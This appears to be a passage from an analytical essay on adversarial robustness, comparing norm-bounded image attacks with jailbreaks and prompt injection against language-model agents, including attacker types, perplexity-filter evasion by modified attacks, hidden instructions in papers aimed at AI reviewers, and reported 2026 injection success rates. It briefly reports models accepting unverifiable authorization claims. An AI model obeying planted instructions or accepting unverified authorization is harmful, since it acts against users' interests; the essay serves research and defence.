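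The claim that an answer can be forbidden whatever the input also needs some qualification. Rando and colleagues themselves mention a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but it reveals no meaningful new weakness because the user already had the text.

Which answers are forbidden can also depend on who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. An answer that would be a failure for one customer may therefore be permitted for another. The set of forbidden answers is then a function $B(u)$ of the user's permissions $u$.

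This doesn't restore a limit on what the user may type, as long as $u$ comes from the account. It becomes a problem if the model relies on the user's own claim about $u$. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests run before release, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

Developers also disagree about what belongs in $B$. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so those models may do it even when nobody attacks them. A combined score then reflects both how well a model resists attacks and what its developers chose to train it to avoid.

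### Limits that researchers add

Without a natural bound, researchers have tried several artificial ones. Some of these make attacks easier to compare but describe few real attackers.

**Fluency.** Some automatic attacks produce gibberish, and a defender can block much of it by measuring perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely sequences of words. Boreiko and colleagues built a simple version by counting pairs of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a collection of one trillion tokens. If $C$ counts how often something occurs, the probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is

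$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

They add one to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. A run of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

If each pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. A run in which every pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000 would exceed the limit, but a run with one very strange pair and six common ones might not.

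They tested five published attacks on ten models with downloadable weights and up to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the results after they modified the attacks to stay within the limit.

| Attack | Designed to write fluent text? | Success without the limit | Success within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
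| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDan | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The filter effectively stopped the original versions of PRS and GCG. Once modified, PRS lost only seven percentage points in success rate and still did far better than the attacks designed for fluency. The drop was larger on Llama 2 7B, an older model, where PRS fell from 82% to 63% because the original attack had relied heavily on pairs of tokens that never occur in the collection. On Llama 3.1 8B, PRS was already using more natural text, and its success rate hardly changed (97% and 96%). These models are small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the filter than about how easy it is to jailbreak a model today.

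Boreiko and colleagues call perplexity a de facto constraint because defenders have proposed filters that use it. It constrains attackers only when the service they target runs such a filter. Boreiko and colleagues also chose this version of perplexity partly because it is convenient for research. Using a language model's own estimate would have made attacks take much more computation, and the team worried that models would then seem robust only because researchers lacked the computing power to attack them properly. A company defending a real service might want attacks to take more computation.

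Perplexity is also a poor substitute for a human reader. A fluent sentence asking an email assistant to forward the user's bank statements has low perplexity but would alarm anyone who noticed it, while a list of part numbers could have high perplexity without alarming anyone. A fluency limit therefore doesn't make a jailbreak a non-suspicious input.

**Length.** Carlini and colleagues let attackers change at most 30 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that still allows about $10^{135}$ different 30-token sequences. But a chatbot user can usually type thousands of words, and Rando and colleagues cite attacks that depend on long inputs, which a 30-token limit would exclude. The limit better fits an attacker who plants text where there is little room, such as the title of a calendar invitation.

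When the limit on inputs is tight, researchers can sometimes work out whether a successful attack exists. Carlini and colleagues constructed cases in which they knew from a brute-force search that some input would work, but the best automatic attacks of the time failed to find it. A model that survives such attacks may therefore still have many undiscovered weaknesses.

Researchers working with images can quickly detect a weak attack by removing the limit on its size and checking that it succeeds every time, as it should when the attacker can replace the whole image. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even attacks with no limit often fail unless people put considerable effort into them. Jailbreak researchers therefore lack both the standard limit on attack size and one of the easiest ways to catch a bad test.

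Requiring one prompt to work for many requests would greatly understate the danger from a user who has only one request. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each harmful request, independently of the others. It would work on all of ten requests only about 11% of the time, but a user with one request would have an 80% chance of success.

The requirement is more realistic for someone who sells jailbreaks or posts them online, since other people will use them for their own requests. But the developer can obtain the prompt too and try to block it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The technique had led the US government to impose export controls. The figure applies to attackers who keep using that technique, and those who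 learn of the classifier have good reason to switch to another.

Attackers who plant instructions for an AI agent have the most need for a prompt that works in many situations, because they usually write it before they know what the user will ask. For example, researchers who hid attacks on agents in desktop wallpaper did not know the user's request in advance.

### Controlling one part of the context

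When a model handles an email or a web page, it reads the attacker's text together with text from the developer and the user. Carlini and colleagues write the whole input as

$$P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},$$

where the attacker writes only $X$, the other two parts are fixed, and $\|$ means that one text follows another. They use this for chatbots, where a user can't change the turn markers, but it describes prompt injection even better. The size of $X$ varies a lot. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as places where a browser agent may meet malicious instructions. A site's owner can write the whole page, while an advertiser controls only one box on it.

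The position of $X$ can matter as much as its size. In the 30-token tests, Carlini and colleagues placed the attacker's text either before or after the user's question. The results below are for the stronger of their two automatic attacks.

| Model | Text before the question | Text after the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, neither a chatbot nor trained to avoid harm | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat but not to avoid harm | 2% | 61% |
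| Vicuna, trained to avoid harm | 6% | 8% |

Moving the text made the attack on LLaMA go from almost never working to working more than half the time. An attacker who plants text in a document generally can't choose where the software will put it relative to the user's request. The low figures for Vicuna may be due as much to weak attacks as to its training, since these attacks missed many inputs that work.

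Rando and colleagues also describe prompt injection as unbounded, since $X$ can be any text and the attack can take several steps. But their explanation for jailbreaks doesn't fit here, because whether an action is an error depends on the input, as it does for pictures. An assistant should send an email if the user asked for it, but not if the request came from a web page.

A tester can judge whether a prompt injection worked without a norm bound, because they write the user's request and know which actions it calls for. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant sent a file to a stranger, the attack worked. Rando and colleagues agree that researchers can often measure success directly, which makes prompt injections easier to score than jailbreaks. They add that a convincing test needs a realistic agent with working tools, and that many studies save effort by simulating one and asking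 a language model to judge the outcome.

The assistant can't solve the problem by ignoring $X$. If an email says a meeting has moved to Thursday, the user probably wants the assistant to change the calendar. A vehicle that has to read road signs faces the same difficulty when someone holds up a misleading one.

### Who else reads the planted text

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers hid instructions in their own papers in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. Software could read the text, but it did not show on the page. An author who does this wants a particular paper accepted, so submitting a different one would not help. The instructions also have to be hidden, because editors, reviewers and later readers would object to a visible request for a good review.

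This comes closer to an indistinguishable perturbation than most attacks on language models, because the visible page can stay exactly as it was. The page only has to look like an ordinary paper, though, since nobody but the author has an earlier version to compare it with. The case also gives no support to norm bounds, because the author can add any amount of text to what the model reads without changing what people see.

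As with other hidden text, a conference can have its software read the words from an image of the page. It can also search each file for invisible text, or plant its own hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. An author who hides instructions takes a lasting risk, because once the paper is public, anyone can find them in a paper with the author's name on it.

Other planted text can look as strange as the attacker likes. If an agent visits hundreds of web pages to compare prices, the user may never open any of them. An attacker who owns one of those pages and built it only for agents has an unconstrained input within it. If people also shop there, a seller who wants the agent to recommend a product faces a content constraint, because the listing must still describe the product and instructions in plain view could put shoppers off.

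Email lies between these cases. A message to someone who uses an AI assistant may have to pass as an invoice or an invitation, because the recipient might read it. It also has to get past the spam filter. But if the assistant processes new mail before the user opens it, the assistant may have already sent the file by the time the user becomes suspicious. The message then needs to look ordinary to the user only if the attacker wants to avoid discovery afterwards.

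Some assistants ask the user to approve each action. The user may never see the message that caused the action, but they see the action itself, so the attacker needs one that looks reasonable. A user might approve paying an invoice to a slightly wrong account, but probably wouldn't approve sending every file on the computer to a stranger.

The table sorts the main attackers, with entries that describe typical cases.

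| Attacker | Part they control | Who may see it | What they need | Access | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user with one question | Their own messages | Developer's filters and staff | A correct, usable answer | Black-box, with an account to lose | Unconstrained |
| Chatbot user after a screenshot | Their own messages | Developer's filters and staff | Any clearly forbidden output | Black-box, with an account to lose | Unconstrained |
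| Person with a downloaded model | The whole input and the weights | Nobody | A correct, usable answer | White-box, with unlimited tries | Unconstrained |
| Author expecting an AI reviewer | Their own paper | Editors, reviewers, readers | A favourable review | Tests on public models, then one submission | Non-suspicious, and often indistinguishable |
| Owner of a page built for agents | One page | Usually nobody | An action, such as sending a file | Many visits, with little feedback | Unconstrained within the page |
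| Seller on a shopping site | One listing | Human shoppers | A recommendation, and a listing that still sells | Public agents to test on | Content-constrained |
| Sender of an email | One message | Recipient, perhaps too late | An action, such as a payment | Repeated messages, if the spam filter allows | Non-suspicious |

### Success rates in 2026

Published rates of successful prompt injection are now very low for some models, but these rates depend on the attacker in the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The originally reported success rates for the majority of these defences were near zero, in tests that often used fixed prompts.

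Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. The first row below comes from the Claude Fable 5 system card, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), and the next two come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and date | Setting | Attacker in the test | Success rate | Claude Opus 4.8, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | 2.09% |
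| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | – |

The rows aren't comparable because they differ in the task and the number of attempts. It also matters whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, the attacker succeeds in about one scenario in 244. If it is the chance that a single attempt works, and attempts are independent, at least one of 200 succeeds 56% of the time. In an earlier browser test with up to 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured the percentage of attacks that worked. The Gray Swan figure is the success rate after all 15 attempts.

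An attacker may get more than 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would grow to about 13% after 100. It would grow much less if a few scenarios were easy to attack and the rest were nearly impossible. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 10,000 agents visit a page and the planted text works on 0.1% of them, the attacker gets ten successes without needing to know which agents are vulnerable.

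The zero success rate against browser agents is impressive, but it covers only 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of what attackers will try, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. They aren't a random sample, since attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Anthropic's earlier browser attacker adapted to the model by trying and combining techniques already known to work. That is a much stronger test than a fixed list of prompts, but it doesn't cover techniques nobody has invented yet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

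Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through material the model reads. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reports an improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model.

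Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat reviewed what they disclosed about their models in early 2026. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but didn't separate them by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models but didn't give absolute rates for each type of agent. A customer couldn't tell from these disclosures which model would better withstand a persistent attacker.

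Common tests are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on commonly used robustness evaluations for the tests to reveal much. Relying on existing attack methods had become a bottleneck, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks. A defender who trains against such a model has to hope that real attackers search in similar ways, a problem the defended Go programs also had.

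A model that resists prompt injection may still comply with a malicious user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model did well against planted instructions but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also assisted most often with harmless security work and dual-use tasks.

Anthropic relies partly on separate classifiers to stop those users. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its testers searched as hard as a determined attacker would. It chose a wider safety margin for both models while working to reduce false alarms, and it accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests in the meantime.

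## The case for norm-bounded robustness as basic science

A norm bound makes results easy to score, whether or not any attacker obeys it. Jailbreak researchers have no such bound, and mostly miss this ease of scoring. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small perturbations for reasons like this, and suggested that researchers present defences against them as contributions to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such work is useful basic research when it reveals fundamental techniques or shortcomings of deep networks, and that it may later matter for security too.

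### Spreading a label to nearby pictures

The norm bound makes scoring easy because every picture within $\epsilon$ of the original can keep the original's label, so a computer can look for errors anywhere in that region without asking a person. This idea goes back to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues.

The main weakness of this argument is that the attack makes some of the original labels wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures on which its best model failed under attack at the usual $8/255$ limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same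 mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into a different animal or vehicle. The others no longer showed anything clear.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from about 90% to 96%. The three team members were about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the poor quality of CIFAR-10 photographs can't explain the whole effect.

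The problem also seems to get worse as defenses improve. Changes that mean nothing to people can fool an undefended network, but fooling a strongly defended one may require changing what the picture appears to show. Testers could drop the invalid pictures, as the study proposes, but an attack on a different model might make different pictures invalid. People would then have to check the results for each new model, and the test would lose much of the convenience that justified it.

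### A toy problem that was supposed to generalise

Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm-bounded test as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would work for other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that this wasn't happening. The best defences trained models directly on the attacks used in the test, and the resulting robustness didn't seem to carry over to other threat models.

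Later evidence is more mixed. In tests by Kang and colleagues, training against small $\ell_\infty$ changes gave substantial protection against other kinds of attack, but far less than training against those attacks directly.

Norm-bounded defences can fail almost completely against changes outside their bound. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network built to resist small $\ell_2$ changes against attacks that may alter only 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels. The more effective attacks left it with roughly 6% to 13% accuracy. Moving a single colour value from 0 to 1 exceeds the usual $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10, which is 0.5, so the defence never covered such changes. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that training on attacked pictures helped networks cope with structural variations but not with different colours. *Auto-ART*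 (2026) tested ten defended models under three norms and reports failures that did not appear under a single norm.

The toy problem itself also remains unsolved. The best published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.07% to 73.71% in 2024, and the leading model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, also from 2024, reaches 75.28%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates how much further researchers could get by training larger models on more pictures. If the artificial training pictures were as good as real ones, its formula for the loss would be

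$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, this puts the ceiling near 90%, close to the estimate for people. Reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The estimate assumes current training methods, so a better algorithm could make it irrelevant.

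The toy problem may still have been a good choice despite this slow progress, because a problem can be hard for interesting reasons. But its popularity isn't good evidence of its value. A sceptical blog post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that researchers like the problem because one short equation defines it and working on it requires no knowledge of a particular application. That would explain both the large number of papers and their weak connection to real systems.

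Researchers may have learned more general lessons from testing the defences than from building them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the checklist that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in 2019 after many defences had failed. Researchers following the checklist design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each search has run long enough. Designing attacks for the particular defence also exposed the weaknesses of recent defences against prompt injection.

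### Necessary but not sufficient

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who may make any change that keeps a picture's content may also make a tiny one. If tiny changes fool the classifier, it can't be robust against that attacker.

The logic is sound, but a model can come closer to meeting a necessary condition for robustness while becoming less robust overall. Kang and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ in training, which made their model worse against the other attacks.

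A secure system also doesn't necessarily need a robust classifier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies can manage without one, because attacks are unlikely or a safeguard outside the model works better. The paper compares costs much as Goodfellow did in his 7.1% example, but assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, that the robust one is equally accurate on attacked and other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one is then worth having only if it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Real defences lose much more. In Bunzel's comparison, defended ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and get only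 47% of attacked pictures right. If the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defence is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors under attack may cost far more than ordinary ones. A fraudster can move the money from a loan out of reach, while a borrower approved by mistake may repay it. The comparison also leaves out training costs, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model. These practical concerns don't weaken the scientific case for the research. Raff and colleagues say that understanding a model's limits under laboratory conditions is valuable in itself, separate from the need for more realistic tests.

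### Worst cases and proofs

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues list several reasons to study adversarial robustness. One of them, testing how an algorithm behaves in the worst case, applies even when there is no attacker. Average performance can hide rare faults. Suppose one in a billion of the permitted changes to a picture makes a classifier fail. A tester who tries a million random changes has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search guided by the gradient may find one in a few steps.

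A precise limit also makes it possible to prove things about a model. Schwinn and colleagues define its weakness at an input $x$ as the largest change in output that any permitted input can cause:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of permitted inputs and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. Any attack the tester finds gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, since the true worst case is at least that bad. A certificate, a mathematical proof about the model, gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the tester knows $\delta^*$ almost exactly. To compute such bounds for "any picture that still shows a cat", the tester would first have to define that phrase mathematically.

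In practice the bounds are often far apart. Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods don't scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, and that both problems are worse for language models.

For many products, a fault that occurs once in a billion random changes probably doesn't matter if nobody is searching for it. It matters more to a scientist who wants to know whether a network has learned what a cat looks like, because such a fault suggests that the network has learned something else.

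### What perturbations reveal about networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which is that networks rely on features that do help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Suppose a faint texture, too weak for people to notice, is more common in photographs of cats. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using that texture, and an attacker can add it to a photograph of a dog.

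This also helps explain why defences lower accuracy. Raff and colleagues note that robust models must give up weak signals that are useful but easy to manipulate. If so, robustness itself causes at least some of the lost accuracy, and better engineering may not recover all of it. The idea is also useful outside image classification. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* connects these non-robust features to the privacy of a model's training data. It uses norm-bounded attacks to measure a property of the model, which works even if no real attacker uses them.

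Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare what networks and people count as an example of something. For each label, they collected pictures to which a network gives more than 90% probability, starting from random static and adjusting it until the network was confident. They then estimated how many independent ways these pictures vary. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

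$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, $d$ is 10. If three directions have variation 4, 1 and 1, $d$ is $36/18 = 2$, because the first direction dominates.

| Set of CIFAR-10 pictures | Participation ratio, out of a possible 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Real photographs with one label | About 10 |
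| Pictures that an undefended network labels confidently | About 3,060 |
| The same for the most robust networks | About 250 |

The set of pictures that an undefended network classifies as cats therefore extends in nearly every direction, so almost any picture is close to one in the set. In a simplified geometric model, the squared distance between two random pictures is about 512, while the squared distance from a random picture to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set gains dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets.

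The adjusted static nearly always still looked like static to people. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, for the labels with the fewest dimensions. One network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable images of a horse, a dog and a deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Nobody had trained that network to draw animals, so this is fairly good evidence that defending against small changes can bring a network's representation of an object closer to ours.

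The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. People also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through a fair amount of noise, so the pictures we would call cats vary in many more ways than photographs of cats do. Nor does the correlation show that fewer dimensions cause robustness, because both could result from training on attacked pictures.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found only a weak overall correlation between how closely a model matched human vision and how well it withstood attack. Researchers also still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore and colleagues list several rival explanations besides their own, including the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Perturbations are a good way to show that networks process images differently from people, but researchers do not yet agree on why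 they do.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. If researchers can't make a classifier behave well on every picture close to a photograph, they may find it even harder to make a language model behave well on every possible text. But a solution for pictures might not help with text, since norm-bounded defences carry over unevenly even from one kind of picture change to another.

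### Two reasons to do the research

In the 2026 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues say there are at least two valid reasons to study attacks on machine learning: to find security weaknesses in real systems, and to understand the subject scientifically. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A paper about a real system can be valuable even if it can't define "harmful" precisely, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should choose a problem that researchers can state formally and measure, as they did with norm-bounded changes. Rando and colleagues see little hope for solving vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on these.

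Schwinn and colleagues suggest some problems of this kind for language models. Researchers could test only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a key only if its input contains a secret phrase. They would then know that a successful input exists, so if an automatic attack fails to find one, the attack is too weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, an attack could also fail because the model is robust.

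Rando and colleagues also record the opposing view, that the field has become harder to measure because it has turned to real security problems. Researchers could have studied toy versions of jailbreaks, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but most chose not to limit the attacker artificially. Schwinn and colleagues provide some evidence for this choice. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. Automatic attacks had not found this, and a test that allowed only a fixed-length prefix would probably have missed it too. Models also change so fast that a simplified problem may be out of date before anyone solves it.

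These are good reasons to have people attack real systems, but the field still needs problems with clear answers. Newer models are generally harder to attack, yet Rando and colleagues warn that this may reflect fewer ordinary failures with little improvement in the worst case. Nobody can tell whether the worst case has improved without a way to measure it. Researchers can do both kinds of work, as long as they don't present a result from one as a result from the other.

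Some norm-bounded research still blurs basic science with security. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) begins by calling adversarial attacks a "serious security threat" in areas such as health care and autonomous driving, then studies how the choice of norm affects the pattern of a perturbation. In its experiments, which use standard image datasets and full knowledge of each model, values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 give the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly, and the usual choices of 1 and 2 are rarely the best. The paper doesn't identify an attacker for whom the difference between 1.4 and 2 would matter.

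Other papers from 2026 give different reasons. Salvatore and colleagues want to understand perception and alignment, and Bunzel wants companies to know how much accuracy they will lose by adopting a defence. By the standard Rando and colleagues propose, the results of Duhme and colleagues could stand as a finding about how norms shape perturbations, and dropping the security claim would not weaken the paper.
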